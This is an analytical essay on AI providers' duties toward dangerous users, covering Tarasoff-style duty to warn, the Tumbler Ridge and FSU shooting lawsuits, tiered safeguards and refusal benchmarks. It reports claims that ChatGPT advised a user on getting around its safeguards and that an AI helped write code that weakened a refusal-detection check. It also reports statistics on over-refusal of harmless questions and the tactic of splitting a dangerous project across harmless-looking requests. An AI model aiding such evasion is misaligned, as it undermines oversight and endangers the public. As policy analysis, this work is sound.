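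Moving users to a weaker model can still reduce the danger. The bird flu researcher spent weeks with two old models that could do little more than help with data and study plans, and Anthropic believes its stronger models would have helped much more. But this benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve.

Companies can warn each other, as Anthropic did, so that they can ban the same people, but an open-weight model may have no provider to warn.

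Refusals can also deprive a provider of the evidence it relies on. Anthropic discovered the chikungunya group because a filter blocked one of the group's requests. The platform's developer later added a test that ran before each new version went live and failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes because the developer had described the aim as reducing excessive refusals. If the test works, Anthropic will have no blocked request to investigate next time.

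## Whether the provider must warn others about a user

A user can still act after being banned. When Anthropic closed the chikungunya platform's accounts, it also voluntarily told the authorities. A duty to warn is a legal obligation to alert the police or a person in danger.

Under US law, most people have no duty to warn others about a dangerous person. Someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder can usually stay silent without becoming liable to the victim. The best-known exception comes from a case about a psychologist, and federal courts must now decide whether a similar exception applies to a chatbot's provider.

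### Tarasoff v. Regents

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

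In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court said that people ordinarily need not control someone else's conduct or warn those it endangers. It made an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim, and held that therapists have one with their patients. Therapists who conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have concluded it by the standards of their profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or calling the police.

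The court also ruled that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They knew about the threat and had held Poddar in custody, but they had no special relationship with either him or Tarasoff. So knowing about a threat was not enough to create the duty.

Later decisions narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The same court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and it protected therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

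Other states disagree with California and with each other. The Texas supreme court refused to adopt the duty in 1999. In 2016 the Washington supreme court extended it to foreseeable victims the patient had never identified.

### What shops and publishers owe

A bookseller does not have to report a customer who buys a book about poisons. Manufacturers have a duty to warn users about their products, whereas a therapist may have to warn other people about a patient.

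The nearest equivalent for suppliers is negligent entrustment, under which someone who hands a gun or a car to a person they know is likely to misuse it can be liable for the harm. A supplier can comply by refusing to hand it over, but ending treatment does not release a therapist from the duty under *Tarasoff*. Banning an alarming user therefore meets a gun shop's duty, though perhaps not a therapist's.

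A court that required more would be treating the provider as an adviser with a client, which would strongly support the consultant view. The material view also gives some support for reporting, although that support comes from legislation. EU law requires businesses that sell certain chemicals used in homemade explosives to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. This duty applies even if the seller has no special relationship with the buyer and does not know who might get hurt.

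### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

An automated system at OpenAI detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to a letter that O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to them because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

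The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had discussed alerting the police about her messages, which included scenarios of gun violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in California in April, accusing it of designing a dangerous product and of deciding not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). In September, people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. The plaintiffs allege negligence and say OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting.

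Much of the dispute is about the decision in June 2025. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations had played any part. His statement leaves open whether the investigators recommended telling the RCMP.

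British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has yet ruled on whether any of these allegations are true.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It also asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no duty to tell the police. The unredacted motion became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In it, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

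OpenAI has a good argument under *Tarasoff* that it is unlike a therapist, who agrees to treat a patient, meets the patient repeatedly and has training in judging danger. It could compare its reviewers to the campus police in that case, who learned of a threat and looked into it but had no duty to warn the victim. California's rule for therapists would also require an identifiable victim. Public accounts of the June 2025 messages mention scenarios of gun violence but no named target, so the plaintiffs' phrase "real people" could be important.

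The plaintiffs can also argue for a duty without relying on the comparison with a therapist. California courts can find a duty when the defendant's own conduct helped to create the danger. Judge Conway used similar reasoning under Florida law when she let Megan Garcia's negligence claims against Character Technologies proceed. If ChatGPT made the attack easier or more likely, OpenAI would have contributed to the danger rather than merely failed to alert anyone to it.

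That makes it important to establish what ChatGPT told her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two Mother Jones magazine articles, one of which relied on unnamed sources. The articles said ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

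OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the user's conversations with ChatGPT selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused her over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions after a series of cautious answers and said she would switch to another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

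These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that its product was badly designed, but they do not show how many dangerous prompts ChatGPT answered, and a few answers could matter more than 1,800 refusals. The figures may also hurt OpenAI on the duty to warn, because 1,800 refusals to one person were ample signs that something was wrong. OpenAI could reply that an automatic refusal does not mean anybody at the company knew about the request.

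### The order to unseal the conversations

OpenAI wanted the court to keep the conversations secret. It cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when companies can disclose their users' messages. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

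Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions. At the plaintiffs' request, she let them remove "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, and references to certain other people. The full logs stayed sealed while the two sides worked out what else to withhold.

Corley's order ruled only on what the public may read, not on whether OpenAI did anything wrong. She described a central issue as how ChatGPT responded to someone who claimed to be a minor with mental health problems, and wrote only that it "allegedly" answered requests for violent fantasies. Her decision to allow the redactions shows that a court can treat a chatbot's answer as too dangerous to republish without first deciding whether the company was at fault for giving it.

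### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. That account came from prosecutors' initial review of the chat logs.

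Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally responsible for it. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He takes the consultant view in its harshest form, treating the chatbot as an adviser who helped plan a killing.

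The comparison leaves out the need to prove intent. Florida juries must normally find that an accomplice consciously intended the crime to happen. A human adviser who answered these questions might have had that intention, or might not have realized that together they suggested a planned crime. ChatGPT cannot stand trial, so prosecutors would need to prove what OpenAI or its employees knew and intended. Uthmeier admitted he was unsure whether the company was criminally liable, and promised to look at who "knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Failing to do what one should have done sounds more like negligence than complicity in murder.

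Uthmeier subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. Those documents could show whether the company had a sensible way of handling threats, but they would reveal little about whether anyone there wanted this attack to succeed.

OpenAI took the publication view. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal. The reply is strong if each question is taken alone, since many gun owners ask which ammunition fits a gun. It is weaker if the same user asked about guns and crowds in a way that revealed a plan, because a chatbot, unlike a library book, can connect one question with the next.

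The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. Paladin's First Amendment defence failed in the *Hit Man* case, but Paladin had conceded that it meant to help criminals.

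The widow's case in Florida looks harder than the one in Canada on the duty to warn. People at OpenAI had reviewed Van Rootselaar's conversations months before she attacked, so the plaintiffs in Canada can point to a time when OpenAI could have warned someone. In Florida, OpenAI denies that it could have known. A duty to warn would help the widow only if it also required OpenAI to look for threats, and *Tarasoff* does not go that far, since the psychologist in that case had already heard the threat.

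Florida has also used the product view. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous.

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI loosened its referral rule after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary explained in the letter that a user might pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, so reviewers no longer need all three to make a referral. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

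O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that the company began revising its criteria before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. The date could matter in court because US judges usually do not let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover earlier improvements. If the new criteria were already in force by February, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody had applied them to old cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March the minister asked OpenAI to apply the new criteria to every message it had flagged in the past year.

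Canada's proposed law on chatbots, Bill C-34, would not require providers to call the police. Under the Parliament of Canada's published text, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The provider would have to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses for police referrals, "if any", and how many it has made. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill lacks a requirement to call the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

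In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot. In the United States, Gluck and Fryc include emergency reports to law enforcement among the measures that chatbot bills can require.

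In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist could disclose a threat even though lawyer-client privilege covered the conversation. A man accused of assault had told the psychiatrist, whom his lawyer had hired, that he planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver. The threat was to an identifiable group, and it could count as imminent without a fixed date.

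These rules set quite different thresholds:

| Rule | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California law on therapists | Serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | Duty to protect, which warning the victim and police can satisfy |
| *Smith v. Jones* | Clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group | Adviser may disclose |
| OpenAI in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Company refers the user to police |
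| OpenAI in February 2026 | Credible and imminent risk, even without a stated target, means or time | Company refers the user to police |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Hosting service must inform the authorities |
| Canada's Bill C-34, as proposed | User expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure | Chatbot must direct the user to human help |

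OpenAI says it does not owe the duty that a therapist owes. Its current rule is wider than that duty in one respect, because it can apply when there is no identifiable victim. It is narrower in another, because it requires the danger to be imminent and California's law on therapists does not. If a user names a victim but plans to wait a year, the therapist's duty might apply when OpenAI's rule does not.

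Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told CKOM that a reporting threshold set by Parliament would probably not differ much from the one OpenAI said it had. But a law could change who bears the consequences of a bad decision. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold with penalties for companies that fail to report, and told paNOW that a clear rule would also protect them.

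Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to companies making the decision at all. He told Bond that the only people who examine the safety systems are those who profit from the technology.

### The cost of unnecessary calls

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, questions whether calling the police would have helped. OpenAI knew only what Van Rootselaar had typed, while police had visited her home several times over her mental health and doctors had hospitalised her involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, but returned them after their lawful owner petitioned.

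This weakens British Columbia's claim about one telephone call, but it doesn't show that the call would have been useless. The police knew about her history and the guns, and OpenAI knew something about what she was imagining. An officer with both kinds of information might have judged the danger differently. OpenAI's limited view gives it reason to doubt its conclusions, including the conclusion that a threat isn't imminent.

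The larger objection is that a duty to warn would expose many people to the police. If 700 million people use AI every week and one in 100,000 writes something alarming, providers would have to consider reporting 7,000 people each week. A law that punished silence but not mistaken reports would push companies to report nearly all of them. US financial institutions, including banks and casinos, already behave somewhat like this. They filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year.

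A police visit can itself be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. Some rough arithmetic helps to show which costs matter most. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a call about a real attacker has a one in ten chance of preventing eight deaths, so it saves 0.8 lives on average. Suppose also that one in 10,000 unnecessary visits ends in a death. Calling would then save more lives than it cost as long as at least one in about 8,000 reported users was a real attacker:

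0.0001 / 0.8 = 1 / 8,000

If the danger of the visits were the only harm, these numbers would justify accepting a very high rate of false alarms. But the calculation leaves out the fear and loss of privacy of thousands of innocent people, and the harm to anyone who stops seeking help because a chatbot might report them. If one in 1,000 reported users were an attacker, 8,000 reports would save about six lives, and six more deaths among people who had stopped asking for help would cancel the benefit.

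Research on therapists suggests that this worry is reasonable. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule, and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by 5%. Dangerous patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The comparison cannot show which of these happened, and other differences between the states could have affected the result. The result also may not apply to chatbots, since losing a therapist is probably worse than losing a chatbot that mostly tells people to find a therapist.

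Chatbot users have weaker confidentiality than a therapist's patients, who have a legal right to it, subject to the exception *Tarasoff* created. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), a Canadian lawyer describes conversations with a chatbot as company records that the company can choose to disclose. Even if the Stored Communications Act applied, it would let providers voluntarily give messages to the authorities when they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law therefore does little to stop OpenAI from calling the police in an emergency, and the argument is about whether the law should require it to.

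Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes requiring providers to warn others about a user. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that liability for failing to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and he prefers that they disclose how they decide whether to report. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), from the US privacy organisation EPIC, goes further and would stop companies from giving the police access to conversations without a proper warrant.

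Even Bill C-34's milder approach has drawn this criticism. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that a chatbot would have to check every conversation to find the few it must interrupt, which could discourage people from discussing crime, extremism or mental health. But the large providers already run automated checks of this kind, and the bill's emergency provision sends the user to a crisis service, not the police.

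The case for a narrow duty to warn is strongest when someone at the company has read the conversation and believes the threat is real. By then most of the loss of privacy has already occurred, and a duty limited to such cases would require no new monitoring. But like section 842(p), it would give a company a reason to review fewer conversations, so a legislature might also have to require some level of review.

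A duty modelled on *Tarasoff* would help much less against biological weapons. The user who sends question (c), about a virus that will not grow, has threatened nobody, and the possible victims of an outbreak are too numerous to identify or warn. The EU's rule for chemical sellers is a better model, because it requires them to report suspicious requests to a designated national contact point. A specialist who received a report about question (c) could look up the user's laboratory, funding and earlier work, which a local police officer would have little idea how to assess.

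## What to grade: the model, the answer or the user

Rules for dangerous knowledge often sort things into tiers, with stricter precautions at each higher tier. The Select Agent rules, for example, put the organisms that worry officials most in Tier 1. People who want tiers for AI still have to choose what to sort, and the precedents support different choices.

On the material view, a regulator grades the model by the most dangerous thing it can do. On the publication view, the provider grades the content of an answer, regardless of who reads it. On the consultant view, the provider grades the user and decides how much to help, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. On the product view, a court considers after an injury whether the chatbot's design was reasonable, and there are no tiers.

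### One student, three questions

Suppose a graduate student who works on a dangerous virus asks a very capable model the three example questions: (a) how the disease spreads, (b) what laboratory methods other scientists have published, and (c) why an attempt to grow the virus failed. The table shows what would happen if each view were applied alone. The last row covers the case where a different user later gets the same answers and causes an outbreak.

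| | Material view | Publication view | Consultant view | Product view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a grade | The model | The answer | The user and the depth of help | Nothing |
| Who decides | A regulator, before anyone uses the model | The provider, with one rule for all readers | The provider, for each user | The provider, when it designs the chatbot; a court afterwards |
| Answer to (a) | Full with a licence, otherwise none | Full | Full | Full |
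| Answer to (b) | Full with a licence, otherwise none | Full, unless the provider thinks the combined methods too dangerous for anyone | An overview, with details after a check on the laboratory | Full, unless a reasonable design would hold some methods back |
| Answer to (c) | Full with a licence, otherwise none | Full for everyone or for no one | Questions about the laboratory and the purpose, then full help or a refusal | Whatever the design allows, probably a refusal if rivals filter such requests |
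| What goes on record | Licence holders, approved users and their requests | The provider's rule, but nothing about readers | The student's identity, stated purpose and the advice | Safety tests, design decisions and reports of harm |
| Who is liable to the victims | The attacker, and the provider even if it was careful | The attacker, and the provider only if it meant to help a crime | The attacker, and a careless provider if the court lets strangers sue an adviser | The attacker, and the provider if a design defect contributed |

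Only the material view restricts question (a). Under that view, the student needs a licence to ask this model how a disease spreads, because the same model could help someone make a weapon. The other views all allow the answer, which is in any encyclopedia.

The publication and consultant views differ most on question (c). Under the publication view, a provider makes one decision for every reader, so it must either help strangers grow dangerous viruses or refuse a student in a well-run laboratory. A consultant can tell the student from the strangers, but only by collecting information about them. Under the publication view, the provider doesn't collect that information, which protects the student's privacy but also means nobody could later connect question (c) with other requests from the same person.

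Liability also differs between the views. Suppose a provider builds a good filter and an attacker finds a way around it. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, the provider pays anyway. Under the product and consultant views, it probably doesn't, because it took reasonable precautions. If it had built no filter, it could be liable under both of those views, but under the publication view it would owe nothing for accurate information that it never meant a criminal to use. For question (a), the victims would probably lose under any view, since they could hardly show that the model's giving such a familiar fact caused their harm.

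### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Companies combine these grades. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or supply critical software. The main concern was the model's skill at hacking, but the restriction covered every use, so a novelist or an accountant could not use it either. This is how the material view works. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol first to trusted organisations, on 26 June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

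On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and this time it graded requests. Classifiers checked for offensive hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier found a match, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

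Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, took advice from experts and retrained it, which produced the 85% cut in August. As a safety margin, the filter still blocks questions that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

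Fable 5.2, the current version, still passes many dual-use questions to another model, now Opus 5. The student would probably get an answer to (a) from Fable. Questions (b) and (c) might both go to Opus 5, but Opus has its own filters, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so the student might get no answer to (c) from either model. A vetted laboratory can apply for looser safeguards through verified access. Anthropic therefore grades the model to decide whether it needs strong filters, the request to decide which model answers, and the user to decide who gets an exception.

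### How OpenAI and Google grade biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also starts with the model. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI does not rate it "Critical", the level for helping experts create new threats.

OpenAI then grades the content. In its tests, it sorts requests into severe, dual-use and benign, and it trains the model to respond differently to each. While the model is in use, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. For ordinary users, forbidden help includes "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment", which is very close to question (c).

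OpenAI can move this line in either direction depending on how it grades the user. If it considers an account risky, it can make the model withhold a wider range of dual-use help from that account. Vetted organisations can get more help than the public, though never in the highest-risk categories. Some of them can use a specialised biology model, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training.

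Google sets a "Critical Capability Level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a lower alert threshold for early warning. *BioTIER* reports that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did reach the alert threshold, and Google added precautionary safeguards to both models.

The BioTIER tests also suggest how Google treats individual requests. In May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the test's high-risk questions, and all the refusals came from the model itself. By 2 July it refused 73.5%, and nearly all the refusals came from a filter outside the model. It answered almost as many harmless questions as before, so greater caution about dangerous requests does not always make a model much less useful. But such a filter only stops the request, whereas a model that declines can still offer the user something safer.

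### Between full help and refusal

OpenAI has trained models to look for that safer answer since GPT-5 in 2025, and calls the approach "safe-completions". The goal is an answer as useful as the rules allow, instead of a choice between full help and a flat refusal. A model might respond to question (c) by explaining in general terms how scientists investigate a failed experiment and suggesting that the student talk to a supervisor, without diagnosing the failure.

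When a question trips its filter, Anthropic instead switches to a weaker model, which gives a complete answer but can do less harm. False alarms then matter less, since a patient wrongly flagged for asking about a blood test still gets a competent reply. The switch also makes it easier for a provider to tolerate a filter that is much too broad. The weaker model keeps improving as well, with Opus 5 replacing Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's substitute for biology between June and August, so the method's safety depends on testing each new substitute too.

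Some middle answers are less deliberate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help designing proteins. About 16% of all responses were partial, meaning the model did the task but hedged and left out something substantial. Nine of the 18 leading models often did this with dual-use requests. A partial answer could be a sensible compromise, or it could give an attacker the important part along with a warning.

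A simple refusal rate can't distinguish these cases. The BioTIER graders count an answer as full if it contains what the user asked for, even with warnings attached, and as a refusal if it offers only general information, so a good safe completion counts as a refusal. That is fair when the request was dangerous, but a model can also avoid a "refusal" by giving a dangerous answer with a disclaimer.

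### When the worst ability sets the level

A tier based on a model's most dangerous ability is simple to enforce because the regulator has to make only one decision, but that decision applies to every question anyone might ask the model.

Controls on a whole model can disrupt ordinary use. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards so that it would identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. People who used Fable for homework or contracts lost it because of a weakness in its hacking safeguards, while a determined attacker could have turned to another model. The controls have since been lifted, and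 Anthropic announced that it was restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

The same problem can occur within a subject. When Fable 5 launched, someone who wanted help understanding a symptom got the weaker model because other biology questions were dangerous. Anthropic reduced this burden by dividing biology into narrower categories, which took weeks of work that a rule covering the whole model would not have required.

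Developers still have good reasons to grade the model. They must decide how well to guard the weights before they know what anyone will ask, which is why ASL-3 depends on the model's abilities. Providers can also use the grade to decide which models need expensive filters. But the grade works much less well as the only rule for what users may learn.

### When each answer gets its own level

Grading each answer allows harmless questions to be answered, but it can miss a dangerous project that someone has split into innocent-looking parts. Suppose a project needs 30 pieces of advice, and a biology student might reasonably ask for 27 of them. A filter that grades each answer separately would stop at most three, which the attacker could then seek from another model.

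OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. If that is right, the provider should look at the whole series of requests, as a consultant who knows a client would.

Providers have begun to look beyond individual requests. Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier to each user, so it can link one person's requests without blaming the other users. But checking more material also creates new mistakes. Anthropic warns that text a user never typed, such as a web page the model found, can trigger a block.

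The BioTIER researchers propose basing access to content on who the user is. They would refuse the most restricted tier, the material most relevant to a catastrophe, even to most scientists. They would open a second tier of dual-use research to verified researchers, and the rest to everyone. Question (a) clearly belongs in the open tier. A detailed answer to (b) or (c) would probably belong in the second tier, or in the most restricted one if the virus were especially dangerous.

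This scheme would let the student get help that a stranger could not, but it does not solve the problem of users who spread a project over many requests. The BioTIER test presents each question without an earlier conversation, so a model can score well on it and still help such a user.

### How often models refuse harmless questions

The BioTIER test includes 144 harmless biology questions, many of them deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and 398 requests that a model should refuse to the general public. These are some of the results for the harmless questions:

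| Model | Results published | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | July 2026 | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July 2026 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.7% |
| Beam | November 2026 | 2.8% |

Most of the 52 models in the July study had wrongful refusal rates below 2%, but many were also poor at refusing dangerous requests. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of wrongful refusals but also refused 96.4% of the high-risk requests, more than any other model. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of them. Reflection likewise found that its Beam model refused slightly more harmless questions than the 12 other models in its comparison but ranked second at refusing dangerous ones.

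These figures overstate what most people experience, because few users ask questions so close to the line, and Sonnet's mistakes were concentrated on such questions. The sample is also small, so Astra's 4.7% is about seven questions. In OpenAI's own test, which used different questions and left out the separate monitoring system, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1% and GPT-5.5 8.3%. Anthropic has not said what share of harmless biology questions Fable still hands to the weaker model.

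Weidener and colleagues tried to separate caution from good judgement. They wrote each request in three versions that differed mainly in the protein involved: an ordinary human protein, one from a fairly dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. They subtracted the share of benign requests a model refused from the share of dual-use requests it refused. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or answers everything.

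Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which suggests that its extra caution fell mainly on harmless requests. But a high score does not always show good judgement. A protein that sticks to a toxin could lead to an antidote, so a model that refuses to design such a protein may be reacting to the toxin's name.

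Results also depend heavily on the test. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of Weidener and colleagues' requests, a third of which were benign, but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk requests. A regulator that relied on either figure alone would badly misjudge the model.

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the refusal rate for high-risk requests rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. If a provider received, hypothetically, 1,000 high-risk requests and a million harmless ones near the boundary, Astra would refuse 167 more of the high-risk requests than Sol and 37,000 more of the harmless ones, or about 220 harmless requests for each extra high-risk one. That may be worthwhile if one of the 167 could lead to an outbreak, but many high-risk requests presumably come from honest researchers too.

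### What a combined scheme costs

A provider that grades the model, the answer and the user must pay to test each new model, run classifiers on every message, employ people to review alarms, and vet applicants for fuller access. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

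Safeguards also need constant retesting. BioTIER repeated its test after a few weeks and found that three of the four models had changed substantially. GPT-5.5's refusals of high-risk requests had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. A licence or safety rating based on the first result would already have been out of date.

Safeguards place some of the burden on users. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, together they stop almost 6%. To discourage organised attacks on its filters, Anthropic also charges usage-based customers for biology requests that it blocks before Fable responds, and it charges separately for the weaker model's answer. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), a mistaken block on a 100,000-token document would cost a researcher about a dollar. The loss of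 privacy is probably more serious, since Anthropic requires conversations to be stored for 30 days for most uses of its strongest models.

### What it cannot do for open-weight models

Most of this scheme depends on a provider. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no one can send a dangerous question to a weaker model or notice that 30 harmless-looking questions belong together.

Open-weight models refuse less, even before anyone removes their refusal training. The most cautious one in the July BioTIER study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the high-risk requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 in most attempts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker would hardly need to divide a project among companies if one permissive model would answer nearly everything. But the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or detailed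 enough to use, so these figures are better evidence of how often the models answer than of how much they could help.

For open-weight models, the important decision comes before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation at that stage, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. Once the weights are public, filters and identity checks on commercial models can restrict access only to help that is better than what the free models give.
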